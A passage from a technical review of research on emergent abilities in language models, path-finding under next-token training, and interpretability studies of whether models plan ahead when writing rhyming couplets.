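where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants. A threshold η in the loss therefore corresponds to a threshold in size of N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). It also makes sense that LLaMA-13B, a smaller model from Meta trained on more text, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

This is better evidence than most of the 2022 curves, but it doesn't establish that the models began to reason at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues did not try continuous measures on the GSM8K problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there. On MMLU, a model must also match its answer to the right letter, so jumps may come from learning the format rather than the subject matter. The 2.2 figure also has no meaning outside these models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

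### Different runs, different curves

Both sides of the dispute had mostly relied on a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, more of the runs succeeded.

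Random variation between training runs can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that 20% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and take the second size for a threshold. In the experiment, some seeds produced jumps and others produced smooth curves. No one-layer model learned to extend addition to longer sums, however wide the researchers made it, so there was also a real minimum. But the size at which most runs succeeded was well above that minimum.

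The two groups remained under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so exact-match scoring alone had not created them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They reset the top layers 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With the 500-million-parameter model, some runs never learned to give a valid answer, while the rest scored at chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model always learned the format. This is indirect evidence about large models, because training even one of them from scratch 80 times would be far too expensive, and the successful runs had mainly learned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

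### Induction heads and grokking

A few studies have followed the internal changes behind a jump as a single model trains. A well-known case is the induction head. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. When a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and later "Mrs" again, a pair of heads can predict "Okafor". The first head, in an earlier layer, records at each token which token came before it. The second finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and copies it. This small, general procedure works even for names the model has never seen.

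Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), found that induction heads form during a short window in training. No change in the training settings was scheduled for that window, and small models trained on different text went through the same change. Afterwards, the models were better at predicting words that repeated an earlier sequence, and worse when an earlier word reappeared but was followed by a different word. A mechanism that copies would be expected to have both effects. The training loss averages over billions of tokens, so the researchers had to look at individual predictions to see these effects.

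More recent work makes the causal link clearer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. When the task was to complete a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then rose abruptly, at a moment that depended on the seed. In some of the smaller models it never rose. When the researchers took attention patterns from the first saved copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy before it, the earlier copy could do most of the task too. The patterns included the two that make up an induction head.

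Larger models learned these patterns earlier on average and more reliably. If researchers stop training at the same point for every size, the larger models will tend to have the ability and the smaller ones won't, so an abrupt change during training can look like an abrupt change with size. Baherwani and colleagues showed this only for small models and simple tasks, such as copying a sequence or working out which person a sentence refers to, so it's unclear how far it applies to multi-step reasoning.

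In grokking, where a network gets new examples right long after memorising the old ones, the score changes abruptly while the network changes gradually. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, trained small transformers to add numbers as on a clock face, with 113 hours instead of 12. On such a clock, 100 + 20 is 7. By the time the networks got new sums right, they had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add the angles using identities such as

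cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Nanda and colleagues identified the parts of the network that did this and measured their growth. In the first phase, the network memorised answers. In the second, the general method gradually took shape alongside them. The error on new sums dropped sharply only in the third phase, after the network lost the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that interference from those answers had held the general method back. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds three stages, and attributes the clean final solution to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so removes components the solution doesn't need.

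The new method appeared earlier than the test score alone would suggest. Large language models may behave differently, because the clock networks fitted their training sums completely before they generalised, while a language model usually doesn't fit its text nearly as closely during pretraining.

### Predicting the next jump

Researchers can predict a model's loss fairly well, but not the loss at which a given ability will appear. Du and colleagues found their threshold only after models had crossed it. Zhao and colleagues think forecasters need to estimate both the chance that a training run will acquire the ability and how well a successful run will perform. Forecasts based on one run per model size leave out the chance of acquiring the ability.

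Some newer methods predict task scores more directly. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) tracks how often the correct token ranks among a model's top few choices. Rank matters when a model always outputs its most probable token, because its answer changes as soon as the correct token moves from second place to first, even if that token's probability has barely changed. Scores rise more steeply when a task requires many correct tokens in a row, much as in Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fits scores to training computation and the amount of relevant text in the prompt. Its formula works well for versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but those sizes differ by less than a factor of two, so this result is still far from forecasting an ability that no existing model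 has.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The metric objection seems right about much of the arithmetic evidence, which was the most prominent. It does not explain why some training runs split into successes and failures even under a continuous measure, or why some attention patterns form abruptly, but the evidence for both comes from much smaller models than the ones that started the dispute. The curves have also become less informative about leading models, because their progress no longer depends on pretraining alone.

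### Reading a scaling curve

The same sudden jump in scores can come from a strict scoring rule, a lucky training run, a newly learned answer format or a new mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checking whether a jump survives a different metric, a different prompt and a split of the test into easy and hard questions, and then looking for a change of mechanism inside the model. The same caution applies to the rising scores of successive GPT models on planning tasks such as Blocksworld. A jump in an exact-match score can still matter a great deal in practice, because a plan with one impossible step fails even if every other step is good.

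A smooth curve does not rule out new mechanisms either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the average score over many runs rose fairly smoothly, although individual runs mostly either succeeded or failed. Something similar may happen within a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that predicting text consists of many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If a model learned thousands of these skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss would still fall smoothly. Planning could be one of these skills, and by the earlier estimate, learning it would hardly change the average loss, even if it happened abruptly.

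## Path-finding on a star-shaped graph: can next-token training teach a model to look ahead?

Steinhardt's argument assumes that a model will tend to learn to plan if planning lowers its training loss. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a small puzzle in which planning would lower the loss, but ordinary training fails to teach it. They blamed next-token training itself and suspected that it would cause the same failure in harder tasks, such as writing a story that requires deciding the ending before writing the opening.

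### The path-star task

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length leave one central node and never meet. Suppose the centre is node 7 and the arms run 7 → 12 → 40 → 3, 7 → 25 → 9 → 31 and 7 → 18 → 6 → 22. The model receives the nine edges in random order, along with the centre and the end of one arm, say 31. It has to write the path 7, 25, 9, 31. The labels and the order of the edges change with every example, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

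The puzzle is easy to solve by working backwards from 31. The only edge into 31 comes from 9, and the only edge into 9 comes from 25, which is next to the centre. But the model must write the path starting from the centre, 7. Three edges leave 7, and nothing about them shows which one leads to 31, so the model has to trace the arm back from 31 in its activations before it writes 25.

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which they predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where they would have written something else. When the model has to predict 9, its input already includes 7 and 25, so it can find the edge that starts at 25 and copy the other end, much as an induction head copies a name. It can get from 9 to 31 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its trainer's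 involuntary cues.

Copying doesn't work for 25, the first choice. Once the model has mastered the shortcut, the later nodes provide no more training signal for tracing an arm backwards, so it has to learn the whole procedure from one token. A partly correct procedure doesn't help, because one wrong step usually leads to the wrong node. If a network had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, it would have 10,000 combinations, and only one would lower the loss. This estimate is pessimistic, as Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, because every step is the same operation and a network that exploited this would have far less to search.

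### Reversed paths and hidden answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer with random starting weights, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different design. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and then faced new graphs of the same shape. GPT-2 Large got this share of paths completely right:

| Arms | Nodes on each path | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Reversed path | Earlier answers hidden |
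|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

After ordinary training, the model chose an arm roughly at random, so with d arms it was right about 1 time in d. It then followed the chosen arm almost perfectly. When the researchers supplied a random first node, models trained on graphs with up to ten arms nearly always continued along that arm, whether or not it led to the goal. The model therefore goes wrong at its first choice, rather than through errors that multiply over a long answer.

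To test whether the shortcut draws the network into a bad solution it would otherwise avoid, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which made the shortcut useless. The model still scored at chance, so the shortcut seems to hurt training by using up the signal that the other nodes would provide.

Reversing the path fixes the problem, because a model that writes 31, 9, 25, 7 only has to look up one edge at each step. This success shows that the network can learn the backward steps, but someone has to know in advance that the answer should be reversed, which is hard to know for a task like writing a novel.

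In the other fix, "teacherless" training, the researchers replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned three of the five shapes in the table this way. During training, it learned to predict the later nodes before the first one, as one would expect if it was working back from the goal. Of the other two models, the small transformer learned only the simplest shape and the other learned none.

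Later researchers have kept the usual input and trained the model to predict several future tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studied a two-layer transformer on a tiny star with two arms. Training it to predict the middle node and the goal together led it to reason backwards from the goal, and an eight-layer model on a star with five arms developed similar attention patterns. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model feed its own activations back into itself for several steps before choosing a token, and trained those steps to match the tokens that came next. This beat ordinary training by a wide margin on mazes and Sudoku. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods of predicting extra tokens made models noticeably worse at predicting the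 next one.

### Small changes that rescue ordinary training

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they said it was unclear whether the failure affected everyday text. They guessed that a model trained on stories may learn to write twists without preparing them, though nobody has tested this. In the plot they imagined, the hero's friend turns on him and later proves to be a double agent. A model in training can predict the revelation from the chapters before it, so the betrayal itself looks like an arbitrary event.

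Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argued that the task fails because of details in its design. Small eight-layer transformers did fail in Frydenlund's version of the original task, even on graphs with nine nodes. But they learned small graphs after any of several changes:

- hiding or scrambling some of the correct earlier nodes during training
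- training on arms of different lengths
- picking the goal from anywhere along an arm, instead of always using its end
- training on a particular kind of branching tree and then testing on stars

Moving the goal shows most clearly why this helps. If the goal is 25, the answer is right next to the centre. The model has to trace back one edge if the goal is 9, and two if it is 31. It learns part of the procedure from the easy cases and extends it to the harder ones. In the original task every example has the full length, so there are no easy cases to learn from. Several of these changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone can't make the task unlearnable.

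Frydenlund also asked models to start by listing the first and last node of each arm as a pair. They succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs. They could identify the first and last nodes but could not match them, although matching only requires following edges and involves no choice. Frydenlund concluded that the difficulty lies in tracing an arm, not in planning. This distinction seems weak, since planning in this task just means tracing an arm before writing its first node.

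All of the changes worked less well as Frydenlund added arms or lengthened them, and the largest graphs in the study had only five arms or 15 nodes to a path. Under conditions closer to the original experiment, moving the goal worked in just 3 of 20 runs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* had more success with graphs of varied shapes and sizes, but its models still had trouble with larger graphs, even with written intermediate steps. So next-token training can teach this kind of looking ahead, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2024 result, but only unreliably and with suitable examples. Ordinary text at least contains problems of many lengths, which should help.

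### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Next-token training also gives a model some reason to prepare for later words. Attention lets each prediction draw on activations from earlier positions, so an error at one word can change how the network processes the words before it. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, the training signal is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

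The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, and those with j > i train the network to compute things now that will help with later predictions. In the path-star task, the later losses fall almost to zero once the model has learned the shortcut, so they contribute almost no gradient to the computation behind the first choice.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguished two ways early activations can come to help with later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help predict the next word. For example, a model might start multiplying as soon as it reads "17 × 23", even though the next few words are "is equal to". With breadcrumbs, whatever helps most with the next word also happens to help later. For example, recognising that a passage is a cricket report helps a model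 predict both the next word and the word ten places on.

To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. They first used an artificial task in which the answer was usually the current number but occasionally a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. Ordinary models computed each sine in advance, even when only 1% of positions needed the sum. Their error there was 0.096, against 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

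Models needed to prepare much less for later words in natural language. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier words scored 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier words. In the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the advantage of ordinary training grew with model size. That fits the idea that larger models prepare more for later words, although these models had ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began.

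*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for a more recent model, Google's Gemma 2. The features that had developed most to help predict later tokens contributed less to predicting the next few words than features that helped predict the current token. But this result is an average over general text, which could easily miss planning that happens in only a few places. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the activations of models trained on strings from an artificial grammar mostly carried information about the next few tokens, while those of models trained on path-finding also carried a good deal of information about later parts of the path.

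### What a perfect next-token predictor would do

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, approached the question mathematically. An energy-based model scores a complete response and turns the score into a probability by comparing it with every other possible response. Looking ahead is built in, but the comparison is hopelessly expensive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ responses of ten tokens. Blondel and colleagues proved that every such model has an exact next-token equivalent. For a text s and a next token y, the next-token score is

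q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y), where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′).

Here r is the token's own contribution to the score of the whole response, and V adds up the value of every possible continuation. If y ends the response, there is no V term. In the star graph above, moving from 7 to 12 is a legal step, but no continuation from 12 reaches 31, so a perfect predictor would give 12 zero probability.

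The proof holds "in function space", meaning that it assumes no limit on what the model can compute. It therefore describes what a perfect next-token predictor would do, but doesn't show whether training will produce one. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already accepted that a next-token model can represent any distribution over sequences, but they objected that training didn't find the right one.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from the equivalence and ask why models in use still seem short-sighted. They propose that a human-written prompt differs from the text a model would produce itself, so the model's plan is uncertain at first. The plan should settle as the model generates more of its own text.

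They asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to list 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The activations predicted nearby guesses much better than distant ones. But prediction eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's. This is weak evidence of planning because the models always chose their most probable token. They often start repeating themselves in that setting, and a repetitive list is easy to predict without any plan.

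In a second experiment, the models were given 64 numbers drawn at random around a set average and had to continue the series. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when the series was one Llama had generated itself. At averages of 30 and −30, however, Llama's first number was further off after its own series, and Qwen showed no significant difference at any average. The early bias seems real, but the explanation for it needs more support.

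### What fits into a single pass

A shortage of layers does not explain the path-star failure. A network that merges sets of reachable nodes can trace a long path with far fewer layers than the path has edges. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ edges across, which is 9 edges for two layers and 6,561 for eight.

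The network learned the general method when most of its training graphs were within its range, but graphs beyond that range pushed it towards a crude rule based on how many edges each node has. Removing the oversized graphs from training led both the simplified and the standard transformers to learn the exact method, so training on harder examples can make a model worse at reasoning.

The number of layers still limits what a model can solve. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the graph's size, so some graphs will be too large for any fixed network. Problems whose steps can't be merged in this way reach the limit sooner. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a chain of thought raises the limit by an amount that depends on the chain's length.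 If the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input, the chain adds little, but growth in proportion to the input adds clear new abilities. In the path-star task, the missing chain of thought is the reversed path.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who tests language models on planning problems, has argued that the models can't be reasoning because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token. Deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms may take very little work or an enormous amount, yet a model takes about the same time to output "yes" either way. In his view, it must be retrieving something that looks like an answer.

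The argument is sound when a model has to answer immediately and problems can be arbitrarily hard. It is weaker for problems that the network has enough layers to solve. The small networks that merge sets of reachable nodes, for example, use a fixed amount of computation on each answer and still search the graph. The argument also doesn't apply directly to a reasoning model, which can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem. But the trouble with large graphs showed that extra computation doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

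### Reasoning steps that the model doesn't write

Models can also combine facts without writing out the intermediate result. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas internally, and when the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model was therefore using the intermediate fact, at least in part, and had not merely memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

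That question takes two hops, from city to state and from state to capital. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, got models to handle up to ten hops by changing the path-star task. They had the model memorise the edges of one graph, with as many as 50,000 nodes, instead of putting a new graph in every prompt. They also trained it on the first step towards three quarters of the arm ends, then tested it on the first step towards the rest. Transformers got up to 100% of these right without writing out any intermediate steps, although the first node is the one that models failed to predict in the original task.

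The models succeeded because they had stored nodes on the same arm as similar lists of numbers. To choose the first step, a model only had to find the neighbour of the centre whose list was most similar to the goal's, a single comparison instead of ten hops. This pattern appeared even when the model trained on separate edges and never saw a path, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain why.

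The number of hops in a question is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a model takes to answer it. Like the tables of reachable nodes in *ALPINE*, this kind of memory helps with a graph the model learned in training, but not with a new one in the prompt. It is also unclear how well this memory carries over to ordinary knowledge. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the results on hidden reasoning in natural language as mixed, and most earlier successes on artificial graphs involved either two hops or at most about 200 nodes.

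## Rhyming couplets: looking for plans inside the network

Writing a rhyming couplet is an easier version of the path-star problem, in ordinary language. The second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the last word of the first, and the words before it have to lead there sensibly. A model could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the last word first and write towards it. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

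### Rabbit and habit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

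Such representations are hard to find because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the neurons using a much larger number of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. In its simplest form, a transcoder takes the activations h that enter a layer's neurons and computes

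z = f(W₁h + b₁), then output ≈ W₂z + b₂,

where z lists how active each feature is, f is a simple function that sets most of the list to zero, and training determines the W's and b's. Anthropic's version covered all the layers together and had 30 million features. To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly. They can then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others, which gives a diagram of the route from prompt to output, called a feature circuit or attribution graph.

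In the carrot couplet, the sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then promoted "rabbit" as the last word of the next line. They also promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".

The diagram describes the transcoder's imitation of Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features by pushing their activity below zero, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. When they injected a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These changes affected the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break.

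They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about a silver moon, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One listed success ends in "hare", so either the feature represents the animal more than the word or the 70% is slightly too high. Injection shows that the model can write towards an ending someone else chose, but suppression is better evidence of what the model does on its own, because it removes something the model had produced itself.

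Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed them in the rest or the model did not always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it had worked. The diagrams also don't show why the model attends to particular earlier words. Because Claude's weights are not public, other groups could not repeat the experiment, so they turned to open models.

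### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

The simplest way to look for a future word in a language model's activations is to train a probe, a small model that predicts something from those activations. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activations at one layer and token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe can predict the rhyme several words before it appears, the activations must contain some information about it.

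But the model may not use that information. For the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could learn to predict the 8 from the activations at the 2, although the 8 has no influence on the 4 or the 6.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in a more natural task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence that introduced an animal. Before Llama-3-8B began to answer, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals it would name, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. Some information about the choice might have been stored at earlier tokens, which the researchers didn't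 change. But the sentences also showed little sign that the models had prepared for a particular animal. In one, a "small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but that description would fit plenty of other animals.

Other probe results need the same caution. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examined the point just before a model writes "a" or "an". In late layers, a probe's top five predictions for the word after the article included the right one about 90% of the time. One would expect this if the coming noun determined the article, but also if the model computed the two separately. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a decoder may learn to reconstruct an outcome the model never computed.

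Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires causal evidence of both forward planning (towards a later word) and backward planning (of the words before it). "The capital of Texas is Austin" could involve forward planning alone. A representation of "Austin" might form at the word "Texas" and later produce the answer, but the model would write "is" regardless of which city came next.

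Researchers test for these effects by changing the activations and watching the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy the activations at a chosen layer and token from one run into the other. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations, such as

v = 1.5 × (average for first lines that rhyme with "pain" − average for first lines that rhyme with "sick").

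If adding the steering vector v at the end of a line about bricks makes the next line end in "rain", something at that position influences the rhyme. Suppressing or injecting a transcoder feature is also a kind of steering, but it has a more specific target.

### "An accountant": planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence comes from a task that needs very little foresight. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the "accountant" sentence and others like it, where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. Of the 458 items, 353 needed "a", which is also much more common than "an" in English.

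All five models got more than 80% of the "a" items right. The two smallest did so by always choosing "a". Accuracy on the "an" items rose in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80% only at 14 billion.

A companion task makes it unlikely that the small models simply couldn't produce the answers. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is" or "are" depending on the number that follows. Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They got the subtraction right but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

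The transcoder showed "accountant" features that were active before the model wrote the article and that activated features for saying "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The "accountant" features had little effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model would write "a" even without a plan.

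The models may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would involve no planning, but they are unlikely to do so with "is 1 dog", which is hardly a stock phrase. The "accountant" feature also seems to raise the probability of "an" through intermediate steps rather than by a simple, direct association. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, most of the effect disappeared.

The ability did not carry over well to Spanish. Models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, and none got more than about 60% of the "la" items right. Few planning features were active, even though the format was nearly the same. These results suggest that the models learned particular cases of planning rather than a general method, although Qwen-3's weaker Spanish may be the whole explanation.

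### How Qwen-3 writes a couplet

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest of the five produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound. Its method looked quite different from Claude's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to "stayed" and retrieve the sound "-ayed". The completed line was "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

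Some features in the models signal that a line is about to end. When the researchers strengthened these features too early in a line, most of the models rhymed more than two words ahead of time. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This makes sense if the models rhyme in response to the end of the line, but not if they have been building towards one chosen word.

Hanna and Ameisen found some forward planning. When they suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from each redirected line and tested whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the words from the original line did, steering towards the new rhyme in both cases. The model reached the new rhyme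 about equally often with either set of words, so the changes to the middle of the line apparently didn't prepare for the new ending.

The 14-billion-parameter model did show signs of planning short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this in the middle of simple children's stories, and some of the stories then included phrases such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models adapted their wording more often, but only about 10% of the best model's outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had new wording that led up to it. The researchers had to judge by hand whether the wording fitted.

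### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were much more positive in *What's the Plan?* They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and concluded that this kind of planning is universal and already present in the smallest. They used 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme groups. For each pair of groups, they computed a steering vector like the one above and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

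Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Without steering, one model continued a first line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

Maar and colleagues tested whether such lines lead up to their rhymes by deleting the first line and the last word, then asking the model to complete what was left. A model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no reason to look for a rhyme, so if it still writes "trick", the words before it must make that ending likely. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

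They also steered the models at the question mark in questions whose answers were nouns. For example, pushing a model away from "eye" and towards "heart" made it use "an" less and "a" more. The article changed in the expected direction in all 23 models. This agrees fairly well with Hanna and Ameisen's results on their article task, although their smallest models couldn't choose "an" correctly without help, and steering can strengthen a weak influence enough to decide the outcome.

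Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced most of the effect in four couplets to two attention heads. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but made much difference only at certain points, usually late in the second line.

### Decodable in many models, used in one

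In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and patching to look for the coming rhyme at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their probes could often identify the rhyme there, about eight tokens early on average. In ordinary text, similar probes did no better at that distance than a guess based on word frequencies, so the models seemed to prepare something specific to the couplet. The signal was generally stronger in larger models.

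Patching gave a very different result. Ma and Rui took pairs of lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the couplet now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break redirected 63% of rhymes at the best layer, layer 33 of 62. In every other model, the effect was close to zero. In the largest Llama model, even replacing the line break's activations at all layers changed only 2% of rhymes, compared with 75% for the last word of the first line.

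Most of these models therefore seem to rely on "fright" itself while they write the second line, and don't appear to use the information about the rhyme that the line break contains. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the influence moves from the word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, which together redirected 57% of the rhymes.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the researchers put the plausible range at 48% to 78%. A steering cross-check on many more lines showed the same contrast between the models. Size alone cannot explain this contrast, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui also point out that the activations at the line break might influence the output only when someone patches them, and matter less in normal writing.

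### The carrot couplet without a plan

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To count this as planning, they required a feature for "habit" to be active earlier in the line. Suppressing the feature there also had to change the next word, change at least one word before the rhyme and remove "habit" from the output. No feature met all these conditions. Features that promoted "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it, when they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion ("had to grab"). The researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

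The evidence of planning was mixed when the same model wrote code. On 60 short Python tasks that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. In one planned solution, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. A feature for the "1" that selects this item was active before the model wrote an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and got the task wrong.

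Some of the code evidence is weaker than the classification suggests. One task asked for a function to find the nth tetrahedral number, whose formula contains the factor (n + 2). The earliest feature classified as a plan for this "2" was active at the word "find" in the instructions. A transformer like this one processes each word without access to later ones, so at "find" it had not yet processed the words specifying which number to find. The feature may have influenced the answer, but it can hardly have been a plan for the formula.

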